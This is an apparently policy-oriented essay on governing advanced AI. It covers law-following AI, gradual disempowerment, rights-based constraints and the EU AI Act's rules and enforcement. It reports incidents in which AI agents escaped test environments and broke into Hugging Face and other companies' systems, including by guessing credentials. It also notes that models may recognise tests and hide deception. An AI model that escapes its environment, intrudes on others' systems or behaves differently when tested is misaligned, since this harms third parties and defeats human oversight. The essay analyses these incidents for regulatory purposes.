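The risk is greater when the user has political power. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) says it is essential to verify that AI agents will obey the law, even when instructed not to, before governments entrust them with public power. A government that wants to do something illegal currently needs the cooperation of many officials, some of whom may refuse. Perfectly obedient agents would remove that obstacle. A developer whose AGI was loyal only to the company would raise a similar problem, and the public could not vote the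 company out.

In practice, alignment already means more than obedience. One of the ten failures Chen and colleagues worked on was complying with disguised harmful requests, where the model should have disobeyed the user. Ordinary law also still applies to people who use a model, so a landlord who breaks housing law is liable whatever tools he used. These are good but partial replies. The developer still decides which requests are harmful, and it has commercial reasons not to refuse too many. Salib and Goldstein (2024), in *AI Risk and the Law of AGI*, welcome new legal proposals against the misuse of AI but consider them insufficient while leading companies race towards AGI.

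### Many aligned systems together

Jan Kulveit and colleagues raise a more unusual worry in their 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment*. Governments and companies serve ordinary people partly because they depend on them as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. If AI systems took over more and more of this work, institutions would need people less, and people would lose leverage over them. This could happen without any system rebelling, because each replacement could be a sensible decision by someone whose AI was doing what they asked.

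Good individual decisions can add up to a bad result. Suppose 100 companies each ask an aligned AI adviser whether to replace their staff. Replacing its staff saves a company €1 million a year, but because the former employees spend less, it also reduces profits across all 100 companies by €1.5 million, or €15,000 each. Every adviser correctly recommends replacement, since its client gains €1 million and loses only €15,000. Once all 100 companies have followed the advice, each has gained €1 million but lost €1.5 million, and the staff have lost their wages.

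Limited experimental evidence suggests that aligning individual AI agents does not guarantee that a group of them will be aligned. According to a summary on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, teams of agents working towards a common goal produced solutions that were more effective but less aligned than those of individual agents. This supports the point only loosely, because the agents in Kulveit's argument work for different owners with different goals.

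Optimists can point out that earlier waves of automation did not leave people powerless, and that people would still be able to vote. Aligned advisers might notice the trap and tell the 100 companies to agree on a limit. But each company would do better by quietly breaking the agreement, so the limit would need enforcement, which usually means law. Gradual disempowerment remains a forecast, and nobody has a good estimate of how likely it is. If the forecast is right, it also counts against relying on rules that test one model at a time, since every model in the example would pass.

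### Promises that developers can withdraw

A developer that aligns its models carefully this year may not do so next year. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that pledge, and the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Because the pledge was voluntary, Anthropic could change it without anyone else's approval. The White House accord that six companies signed in September 2026 is also voluntary.

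There is a reasonable case for what Anthropic did. If a careful company stops while its rivals continue, the rivals take the lead and the pause may achieve nothing. Companies can also do more than they have promised. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch, and paused training for its most capable systems until, Bloomberg reports, it had cut off the models' internet access.

Governments also go back on their commitments, as the EU did when it postponed its human oversight duties. But a legislature has to change the law openly, and the change applies to every company at once. Applying the same rule to every company also deals with Anthropic's difficulty, because a company loses much less by pausing when its competitors have to pause too. This works only if the rule applies to those competitors wherever they are.

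### Taking values from the law

Some researchers would avoid the problem of choosing values by using ones that societies have already written down. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose designing AI agents to obey human laws. They define these agents as systems that can do anything a human expert can do in front of a computer, according to LawAI's *Proceedings of the 2025 workshop on law following AI*. O'Keefe's earlier essay *Law-Following AI 1* describes a system that rigorously obeys a defined set of laws, whether or not the person it works for wants it to. The system interprets those laws as a lawyer would and assumes they apply to it as they would to a human.

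The proposal would give agents legal duties of their own without the full rights of a legal person. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, calls this the framework's central innovation and looks for existing analogues, including one in Spanish law.

Law-following would answer much of the objection about users, since an agent would refuse a criminal instruction from its owner. It would also help with the three rules for an assistant that discovers a crime, because legislatures have already decided when crimes must be reported and when helping makes someone an accomplice, so the developer wouldn't need to. Many countries require banks to report suspected money laundering but don't require private citizens to report every offence they learn of. An agent working in a bank would report its suspicions, while a personal assistant usually wouldn't have to. Either agent would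 have to stop helping if helping made it an accomplice.

Designing an agent to obey the law would still leave large gaps. An agent that worked in several countries would need to know which country's law takes priority. If it obeyed every law, it would also obey unjust ones. Much of what an AGI could do would be new, so no law would yet forbid it. Outsiders would also have to certify that the agent obeyed the law even when it did not expect a test.

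Bajgar and Horenovsky (2022), in *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, propose a narrower goal, which is for AI systems to respect negative rights. These are rights not to be interfered with, such as the rights to life and property and the right not to be tortured. Positive rights, such as the right to education, entitle people to receive something, and it would make little sense to require every AI system to provide schooling. Negative rights would instead limit what a system could do while pursuing its other goals. In their example, a machine that has to keep a house clean could do so effectively by getting rid of the inhabitants, and the limits would rule that method out.

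They also give the abstract rights a practical meaning by defining a behaviour as compliant with human rights if a particular system of courts or similar bodies would judge it so. An AI system would learn to predict those judgments, partly from past cases, and before acting would discard any plan likely to break the rules. When unsure, it would choose a safer plan or ask a human. The European Court of Human Rights alone has issued more than 60,000 judgments, but nearly all concern the conduct of people, organisations and states. Human rights law also still places its duties mainly on states.

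One technical difficulty is that a valuable enough goal could outweigh any penalty for violating rights. Bajgar and Horenovsky suggest capping the reward a system can earn from its main task. If doing nothing earns zero, the greatest risk the system would ever accept is then:

maximum risk = maximum reward ÷ penalty for a violation

With a maximum reward of 100 and a penalty of 10,000, the limit would be a 1% chance of violating rights per plan. A system that carried out a million plans at that limit would violate rights about 10,000 times. The penalty for an AGI would have to be far higher, and Bajgar and Horenovsky leave open whether every useful task can have a capped reward.

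Bajgar and Horenovsky chose negative rights because people who disagree about ethics can still agree on them. A religious believer and a secular liberal may both oppose torture without accepting each other's reasons. Practically every country protects life, physical integrity and property to some extent. They add that even authoritarian governments would not want AI systems to violate rights without being told to.

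The proposal therefore resolves the disagreement over values in the clearest cases, but in harder ones people would still disagree about how to interpret the rights. Bajgar and Horenovsky accept that no one can say in advance whether free speech or privacy should prevail when they conflict, and that a court has to weigh them in each case. They would leave room for regional differences, and they suggest that cautious systems could avoid anything that might count as a violation anywhere. A system can't follow that advice when every option might be a violation somewhere. For example, an AI moderator deciding whether to remove a post about someone's private life could violate privacy in one country by leaving it up and free speech in another by taking it down.

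Moving the dispute to a court is still an improvement. Judges have to give reasons, the losing side can often appeal, and later decisions can correct earlier ones. But a system that aims to act as judges would approve has an incentive to influence the judges, which Bajgar and Horenovsky regard as one of the main open problems. They suggest that future judges, with better AI tools, could revise old rulings and penalise deception that came to light. They also concede that their proposal gives only limited protection against harms that emerge from society as a whole, and gradual disempowerment is one of those harms.

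Both proposals rely on public institutions to supply the values. Bajgar and Horenovsky would begin with an international convention listing the protected rights, have national courts enforce it against companies, and possibly add an international agency to monitor AI systems. Without a public body to give rulings, a system trained to predict rulings could learn only from its developer's opinion of what the law should be.

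## How the EU AI Act regulates the most capable models

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to inspect the most capable AI models, fine the companies that make them, and press for a model's removal from the European market. But developers don't need the Commission's approval to train or release these models. Instead, the AI Act mainly requires developers to assess their own models and lets the Commission check the results.

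The rules are easiest to follow with an example. Suppose a company plans a language model with 400 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens of training text. By the rule of thumb for training compute, it will need:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP

### From definition to notification

The company's model will easily count as a general-purpose AI model. According to the definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*, such a model must be able to perform many distinct tasks, and developers must be able to build it into a variety of other products. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable* reports that the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these rules, has guidelines that count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23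 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The company's model will use 720 times that much compute.

The model's capabilities determine whether it also has systemic risk. Under *Article 51* in the European Commission's consolidated text, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and therefore systemic risk, if its training takes more than 10^25 FLOP. The company's model will take about seven times that amount. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts.

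Article 52 requires the company to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. If training takes 90 days at a steady rate, the model will pass 10^25 FLOP on the thirteenth day. But the company will have known this much earlier, because it has to reserve the chips in advance. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* includes this point among the reasons for the rule. The notice may therefore be due before training starts, when there are no capabilities to test and the Commission learns only that a large model is coming.

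The company can try to rebut the presumption by showing that, exceptionally, its model presents no systemic risk despite its training compute. The evidence must concern the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). If the Commission rejects the argument, the classification stands.

### Grok 4 and the threshold

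The threshold is low compared with the largest training runs. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimated that Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, or 50 times the threshold. The ten thousand chips that could reach 10^25 FLOP in twelve days would need about 19 months to train Grok 4.

A drawback of a low threshold is that it covers models well behind the frontier, whose developers must then comply or argue for an exemption. But it can also still cover highly capable models as training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given level of ability halved every year, it would take between five and six years before a model as capable as Grok 4 could be trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when technical progress makes this necessary.

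A model's release date can matter more than its training compute. The duties on developers took effect on 2 August 2025, but models already on the EU market by then have until August 2027 to comply. xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025. If it made the model available in the EU immediately, xAI got two extra years to comply, even though the model is 50 times over the compute threshold.

### The developer's legal duties

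Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose model. The provider must document how it trained and tested the model and give this documentation to the AI Office on request. It must tell businesses that build on the model what it can and cannot do. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Developers who release a model's parameters under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the duties to document the model and inform businesses that build on it, unless the model has systemic risk.

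Since the company's model does have systemic risk, Article 55 adds four duties:

- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave
- assess and mitigate systemic risks in the EU that may come from developing, releasing or using the model
- keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

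The first two duties, in Article 55 of the AI Act, leave the company a lot of freedom. The article doesn't specify which tests to run or what result is good enough, and it doesn't forbid the release of a model with any particular capability. It also doesn't mention loss of control.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The details come from a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright help companies meet Article 53. A third chapter, on safety and security, is for developers of models with systemic risk.

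Under that chapter, a signatory must always assess four risks: loss of control; help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; help with cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation, such as influencing the beliefs of large numbers of people. The signatory must also look for any other systemic risks its model might pose.

Most of the work comes before release. If the example company signed, it would first write a framework describing how it assesses and limits risk. The framework has to define risk tiers, mostly levels of capability at which a model becomes markedly more dangerous, and include at least one tier the model has not yet reached. During training, the company would run lighter tests at points it had fixed in advance. It would then carry out a full assessment, normally with independent evaluators as well as its own staff, and decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable.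 If it was not, the company could not release the model.

This decision must include a safety margin, because tests can understate what a model can do. Suppose the company places a model in its dangerous cyber tier if the model completes half of a set of difficult hacking tasks. Its model completes 40%, and the company has chosen a margin of 15 percentage points. Since 40 + 15 is more than 50, the company must treat the model as if it had reached the tier, and either add the safeguards planned for that tier or hold the model back.

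Finally, the company sends the AI Office a report with its test results and its reasons for thinking the release acceptable. The report is normally due by the day of release, so the AI Office may have little time to study it before customers start using the model. The company also sets its own tiers and margin. The Code opens this process to outside evaluators and the AI Office, but the company still decides whether to release the model.

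Once a model is released, the Act requires the company to report incidents, and the Code sets the deadlines. A signatory has two days to make a first report of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and ten for a death. The deadlines run from when the company learns that its model was involved, so they do not speed up detection.

### Signatories and everyone else

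Signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). In 2025, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

A company that does not sign the Code has the same legal duties, and under *Article 55* it must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". This probably means comparing its own measures with the Code's and explaining any differences. In its first information requests, the Commission assumed that developers had either signed the Code or complied with its three chapters in another way, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission therefore seems to use the Code to judge even companies that rejected it.

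Companies that sign the Code can rely on it to demonstrate compliance, and the Commission must take their commitments under it into account when setting a fine. But the Act gives a formal presumption of compliance only to companies that follow official European standards.

### Whether anyone can estimate the risk

The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Federico Faroldi argued in *Risk and artificial general intelligence* (AI & Society, 2024) that such definitions are poorly suited to AGI and that the Act's risk-based approach is inadequate for truly general agents.

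For a familiar machine the definition works well. An engineer can count how often a type of brake fails and how bad the resulting accidents are. A truly general agent has no fixed list of tasks, so nobody can list all the ways it might fail. There are also no past AGI catastrophes to count. Suppose three experts agree that a loss of control would kill 10 million people but put its annual probability at 1 in 100, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. The expected number of deaths per year would be:

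- 10,000,000 × 1/100 = 100,000
- 10,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 1,000
- 10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 10

The first figure would justify stopping almost any project, while the third might seem acceptable given the benefits. No data show which expert is right.

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds related problems with existing AI agents. It argues that the Act tacitly assumes that a model has clear boundaries when deployed, that its risks then stay fairly stable, and that each human actor has a well-defined role. Agents fit all three assumptions poorly because they act on their own, use outside tools and adapt as they work.

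The best reply is that the Code's risk tiers depend largely on capability. A tester can find out whether a model can break into a well-defended network without knowing how likely anyone is to use it that way. A rule that requires specific safeguards at a given level of ability can then work even if the three experts never agree. This reply works well for cyberattacks and biological weapons, where people already know which abilities are dangerous and can build tests for them.

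The Code's approach is less convincing for loss of control, because that risk depends on what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. The Code requires signatories to consider such tendencies, including deception, but a model that recognises a test may hide them. Signatories must also still estimate how probable and how severe the harm would be, although they may give the estimate in words or as a score. The experts' disagreement about probability therefore still matters when a company decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

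The Code partly addresses the concern that risks change after release by requiring signatories to keep monitoring their models and update their reports, but its assessments still centre on individual models. Gardhouse and colleagues expect rules built around separate models or systems to miss risks that arise when agents operate in the real world. The Hugging Face incident lends this some support, because a test of a single agent could easily have missed what the agents did together.

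The objection is strong against any claim to have calculated the risk of AGI. It does not show that the Act is useless, because a rule tied to a measured capability does not require that calculation. The rule's success depends on whether the tests find the capability in time and whether the company has set the tier at the right level.

### What the Commission can do

The duties on developers applied for a year before the European Commission could enforce them. The Commission still prefers to begin with informal "technical compliance dialogues" with developers and keep its formal powers in reserve, according to its document *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

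Under Article 91, the Commission can request a developer's documentation and any other information it needs to judge compliance. If this information is not enough, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission request the model's weights (the parameters it learned in training), its source code, the infrastructure it runs on, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logs that would record what the inspectors do. A public body can therefore run tests that the developer never sees and cannot lawfully refuse. This addresses one of the difficulties in certifying alignment, although a model might still recognise that it is being tested.

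If the Commission finds a problem, Article 93 lets it request three kinds of measures. It can ask a developer to comply with the duties in Article 53 or to appoint an EU representative under Article 54. It can ask for mitigation if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Oddly, the power to request compliance omits Article 55, which contains the main safety duties, so the Commission would need to use one of the other measures or a fine if a developer breached those. Although the Act calls these measures requests, a developer that ignores one can be fined.

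In urgent cases, the implementing regulation allows the Commission to order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. This is the closest EU law comes to a power to refuse permission. These measures require a risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act. If a developer had followed every rule and still produced a dangerous model, the case would not meet the second condition, and the Commission would have to use Article 93 instead.

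### How large a fine can be

Article 101 allows a fine if a developer intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, gives misleading information, ignores a requested measure or refuses access to its model. The ceiling depends on the developer's worldwide turnover (its total sales) in the previous financial year:

maximum fine = 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher

For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the ceiling is 3% of turnover, or €1.2 billion. For a company with a turnover of €200 million, 3% would be only €6 million, so the ceiling is €15 million, or 7.5% of its turnover. The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million.

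A fine of €1.2 billion equals about 11 days of sales for a company that sells €40 billion a year. The maximum fine is based on the previous year's turnover, so it is a smaller share of current sales for a fast-growing company. If the same company's turnover had been only €10 billion the year before, the most it could pay would be €300 million, or 0.75% of its current sales. A developer that expected a big commercial advantage from releasing a model early might accept that risk, though it would probably worry more about losing the European market.

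The developer has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, and the Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. The Commission normally has five years after the conduct to impose one. Each request for information restarts that period, up to a total of ten years, so the Commission can ask questions first without losing its chance to punish a breach.

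### Enforcement so far

The Commission sent its first formal information requests in late August 2026. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of requests covered safety, security, outside evaluation and post-release monitoring, and its recipients included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training content and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

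The Commission's tone hardened after the summer's incidents. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order", and added that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. This was the first time it had publicly raised a recall over specific incidents, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). Etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported that the Commission was also building secure test environments to examine advanced models itself.

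In October the Commission was still reviewing the companies' replies. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, maintained that the EU had adequate tools to deal with AI systems that escaped control, according to Arab48. On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had occurred, how many were in Europe and which models were involved.

Virkkunen said the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic again because it still lacked an overall picture of AI incidents, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

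Virkkunen said the next step could be a formal investigation. Public reports up to late November don't mention any fine or forced withdrawal. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that civil society groups were by then urging EU leaders to back full enforcement.

Three months is a short time for a new regulator, and starting with questions is normal. But on METR's trend, the length of tasks that models can complete would have grown by nearly half in the 74 days between 24 August and 6 November.

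Staffing is another constraint. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 people in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Reading the 70,000 messages and files from the Hugging Face incident at 30 seconds each would take the whole unit about two working days. The unit could manage that for one incident, but not for a steady stream of them across dozens of companies. The Commission can appoint outside experts, but it must check whether they have had contracts with AI developers in at least the previous 12 months, and many of the best-qualified evaluators work for those developers. By October, the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resources of its enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

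### The Act and the six questions

1. The Act binds companies that provide general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they have their headquarters. Signing the Code is voluntary.
2. Notification can be due before training begins, and the duty to assess risk mentions development as well as release. The clearest duties, and most of the Commission's practical leverage, concern models on the market.
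3. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. They don't need permission to build or release them.
4. Developers check their own models first, usually with outside evaluators if they have signed the Code. The AI Office can then demand documents and test a model itself.
5. A breach can lead to a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission can seek to have the model withdrawn.
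6. Neither the United States nor China has joined the system as a state, and Virkkunen has acknowledged Washington's opposition to international regulation of AI, according to Uuk. Their companies are inside it when they sell in the EU. Several US developers have signed the Code, and Chinese companies were among those that received the Commission's requests in August, Arab48 reports.

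## Where the reach of EU law ends

The European Commission says the AI Act is enough. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier calls the rules "fully fit for purpose", according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* But some EU lawmakers and officials see gaps in the law and doubt that the Commission wants a fight with AI companies, most of which are American.

There is a serious argument for the Commission's view, because EU law can change what companies do far outside Europe.

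### The Brussels effect

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 to describe how EU standards spread beyond Europe. A company that must meet those standards to sell in Europe often finds it cheaper to meet them everywhere. When the EU's data protection regulation took effect in 2018, for example, Microsoft extended its main rights to customers worldwide. If the AI Act worked the same way, US developers would test and secure their models to EU standards for users everywhere, without any state having to sign a treaty.

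Bradford gives five conditions for the effect:

1. The market is so large that companies won't abandon it.
2. The regulator has the expertise and powers to enforce its rules, and the will to use them.
3. The rules are stricter than those elsewhere, so a company that meets them can usually sell anywhere.
4. The rules apply to something that can't move away, such as consumers.
5. Making different versions for different markets is difficult or expensive.

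The EU's market is easily large enough to meet the first condition for today's AI products. The EU has about 450 million people, and most leading developers have signed its Code of Practice to sell to them. Market size would matter less for AGI if a developer could earn more by using the system than by selling access to it.

Regulatory capacity is weaker. The Commission is willing to fine American companies, and in July 2026 it announced a €890 million penalty against Google under a different law (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). But the AI Office has only about 125 staff for all its work, even after an expansion of 38 people reported in July (AP, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, 2026). Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, considers that number nowhere near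 enough.

The EU's rules are stricter than US federal law, which has no comparable statute for the most capable models. But they let developers set their own risk tiers, which is fairly lenient.

The fourth condition holds for the use of AI models but not for their training. European users will stay in the EU whatever its rules on chatbots, but companies can train models anywhere and already do most of their training outside the EU.

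Whether developers can offer a separate product in the EU depends on what the rule requires. Training a second model for Europe would be extremely expensive, and the results of a safety test that satisfies the Commission are just as informative to customers in Texas. But developers can easily restrict access by region. In 2024 Meta released image-reading versions of its Llama 3.2 models under a licence that gave no rights to people living in the EU or companies based there. Meta's main complaint was about data protection rather than the AI Act, but a developer could respond to the Act in the same way.

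An invented example shows when a company would choose one worldwide standard. Suppose that keeping a separate European version costs €300 million a year, while applying the EU standard everywhere costs €50 million. The company will use the EU standard everywhere. Now suppose the EU also requires a two-month delay before release, and that waiting two months in the rest of the world would cost €1 billion:

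- one standard everywhere: €50 million + €1 billion = €1.05 billion
- separate treatment for Europe: €300 million

If an EU rule would delay a model, the company will release it on time elsewhere and make Europeans wait. The Brussels effect, in which companies follow EU rules worldwide, is therefore strongest for tests and paperwork, and weakest for rules that slow a developer down in a race. The rules that slow developers down are the most likely to matter for AGI.

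In 2022, Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung expected parts of the draft Act to have a Brussels effect, but their analysis predates the rules for general-purpose models. Mathias Risse, in *A Commentary on Why Global AI Governance is Failing Human Rights*, thinks the effect works best when the regulated activity is fairly visible. He calls European leverage over the training and design of the most powerful systems "partial at best".

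Bradford's conditions also don't cover harm from AI systems that are kept off the European market. Excluding a product from the market protects only the people who would have used it. A toymaker that leaves Europe to avoid a safety rule can no longer hurt European children with its toys, but if an AI developer leaves and then loses control of its model, the model can still attack a European hospital over the internet.

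### What the Act leaves out

The duties on general-purpose models apply to companies that place a model on the EU market. Under Article 3, this means supplying it there for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not customers pay. A US company that trains a model but does not offer it to anyone in Europe has not placed it on the EU market, however dangerous the model is.

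Article 2 also covers some foreign companies that sell nothing in the EU, if people use the output of their AI systems there. It would cover a recruiter in New York that used AI to rank applicants for a bank in Paris. Gardhouse and colleagues read the rule as covering general-purpose models too, but its text mentions only AI systems. The rule seems a weak basis for applying the main safety duties to a model that its developer has not released.

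The Act also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private contractor operates them. A developer that sells the same model to an army and to the public still has duties under the Act. But if a government took over an AGI project and kept the model for its security services, the Act would not apply. The EU could not easily change this, because its founding treaties leave national security to the member states.

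Article 2(6) also excludes systems and models made solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market. This second exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. Both exclusions make sense for most technologies. A university shouldn't need a compliance department to run an experiment, and a prototype car on a closed track endangers very few people.

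An AI agent in a badly sealed test environment can reach the rest of the world. By September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all reported that their models got into other organisations' systems during tests. In Google's case, a Gemini model entered three companies' systems after finding information online and guessing credentials, according to Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*.

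Benifei and three other members of the European Parliament say that the rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase". The Commission rejects this. Regnier says it can enforce the Act "starting from the testing phase", provided the developer loses control and this affects the EU's internal market.

The text offers some support to both sides. Article 55 requires developers to deal with systemic risks that may come from a model's development, which would mean little if development were wholly exempt. But Article 2(8) contains no exception for loss of control. Its exception for real-world testing doesn't fit an escaped agent very well, since the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial, outside a laboratory, meant to gather data and check that the system complies, and OpenAI planned no such trial on Hugging Face. Only the Court of Justice can settle the question, and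 it has not yet had a case.

The four lawmakers also object that the EU shelved a plan for AI liability rules, which would have made it easier to hold developers responsible for harm. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, says it is unclear who is ultimately responsible if a model hacks a website after its developer has sold it. He adds that other EU laws would help, including those on cybersecurity and data protection.

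### Internal use

A company that built AGI would probably use it internally before selling it, for instance to write software or design the next model. The most relevant passage in the Act is Recital 97, in the preamble. It states that the duties on models should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes, as long as those processes aren't essential for providing a product or service to others and the use doesn't affect people's rights.

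A model that only summarises a company's meetings is clearly exempt, but one that writes most of the code for the company's next product is harder to classify. The developer could argue that its engineers could have written the code themselves, so the model was helpful but not essential. The Commission could reply that the product would not exist in its present form without the model. If an internal agent breaks into someone else's computers and copies personal data, the second condition fails and the exemption no longer applies.

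However, a model that loses the exemption comes under the Act only if the company has placed it on the market. Recital 97 treats a model as placed on the market if its developer builds it into its own system and then sells that system or puts it into service. Putting a system into service can include a company's own use, but under Article 3 that use must be "in the Union". An engineer who runs an unreleased model in Dublin might therefore bring it under the Act, while a colleague doing the same work in San Francisco would not.

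A recital also carries less weight than an article. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but a recital can't create a duty or exemption that the articles don't support. A developer that relied on recital 97 would be taking a legal risk, and so would a regulator that relied on the opposite reading.

The Commission could also argue that EU law covers some unreleased models, at least those from companies that already sell in Europe. Its 2025 guidelines treat everything a developer builds from one large training run as versions of the same model, so the developer's duties could extend to an unreleased version if another version is on sale. A developer could avoid this by starting a new training run, as many would for a major advance anyway.

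### The Act and the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, so the incident tests most of these rules at once. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful, unreleased OpenAI model, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026).

The unreleased model was not on the EU market, unless it was a version of one that was. It is less clear whether GPT-5.6 Sol was on the market. Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that at the end of June OpenAI had delayed the model's full public launch at the US government's request and was giving access only to a small group of vetted partners. If one of those partners was in the EU, or if OpenAI had opened access there before the evaluation began on 9 July, GPT-5.6 Sol was on the EU market,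 and the exclusion for testing before release would not cover OpenAI's use of it.

In that case, OpenAI already had the duties in Article 55, including the duty to report serious incidents. These duties had applied since August 2025, and the extra time for older models would not have covered a model from 2026.

It is unclear whether this incident was "serious" in the legal sense. According to DLA Piper (2025), a serious incident must have one of four results: death or serious harm to someone's health; a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights; or serious harm to property or the environment. The intruders obtained some credentials and internal datasets, which might count as harm to property, or as a breach of data protection rules if the datasets contained personal information, but the definition was plainly not written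 with escaped agents in mind.

Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that OpenAI was required to report the incident, but that a future one might be exempt. If the unreleased model had acted alone and done the same damage, it would have been much less clear that OpenAI had to report it.

OpenAI and Anthropic both informed the Commission of their incidents before they became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. But OpenAI filed no formal report on the later RubyGems incident, a Commission spokesman confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office knew about that incident and was in contact with the company. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has made clear that a report is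 not an admission of wrongdoing, which gives companies some reason to report even doubtful cases.

The Commission could not have forced OpenAI to hand over anything in July, because its powers to demand documents, test models and interview staff began on 2 August. Citing Euronews, Constantin (2026) reports in *AI must remain under human direction* that OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the AI Office documents, but that the office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. In its first requests to leading developers, the Commission asked, among other things, whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

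Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that experts doubt the Act applies to these incidents. It also cites a Commission official who told Euronews that the Act could apply if a model escaped its test environment and this affected the EU market. The dispute may not matter in practice while the Commission is only asking questions, because OpenAI and Anthropic sell in Europe and have good reasons to answer.

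If the Commission imposed a fine, the dispute would probably go to court. OpenAI could argue that the article on fines did not apply until 2 August, so the Commission could not fine it for what happened in July, even if that broke the rules. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that inadequate security continued after that date.

### Another government's decision

The EU can stop a company from selling a model to Europeans, but it can't make a company or another government let Europeans use one, as a case in June 2026 showed.

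On 12 June, the US government issued an export control directive ordering Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The directive also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that a US official confirmed the directive, and calls it the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

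Anthropic said the government's letter gave no details, but the company understood that the government was worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It said the method had revealed only minor, known software flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic supported letting the government block unsafe releases, but under a transparent process set out in law.

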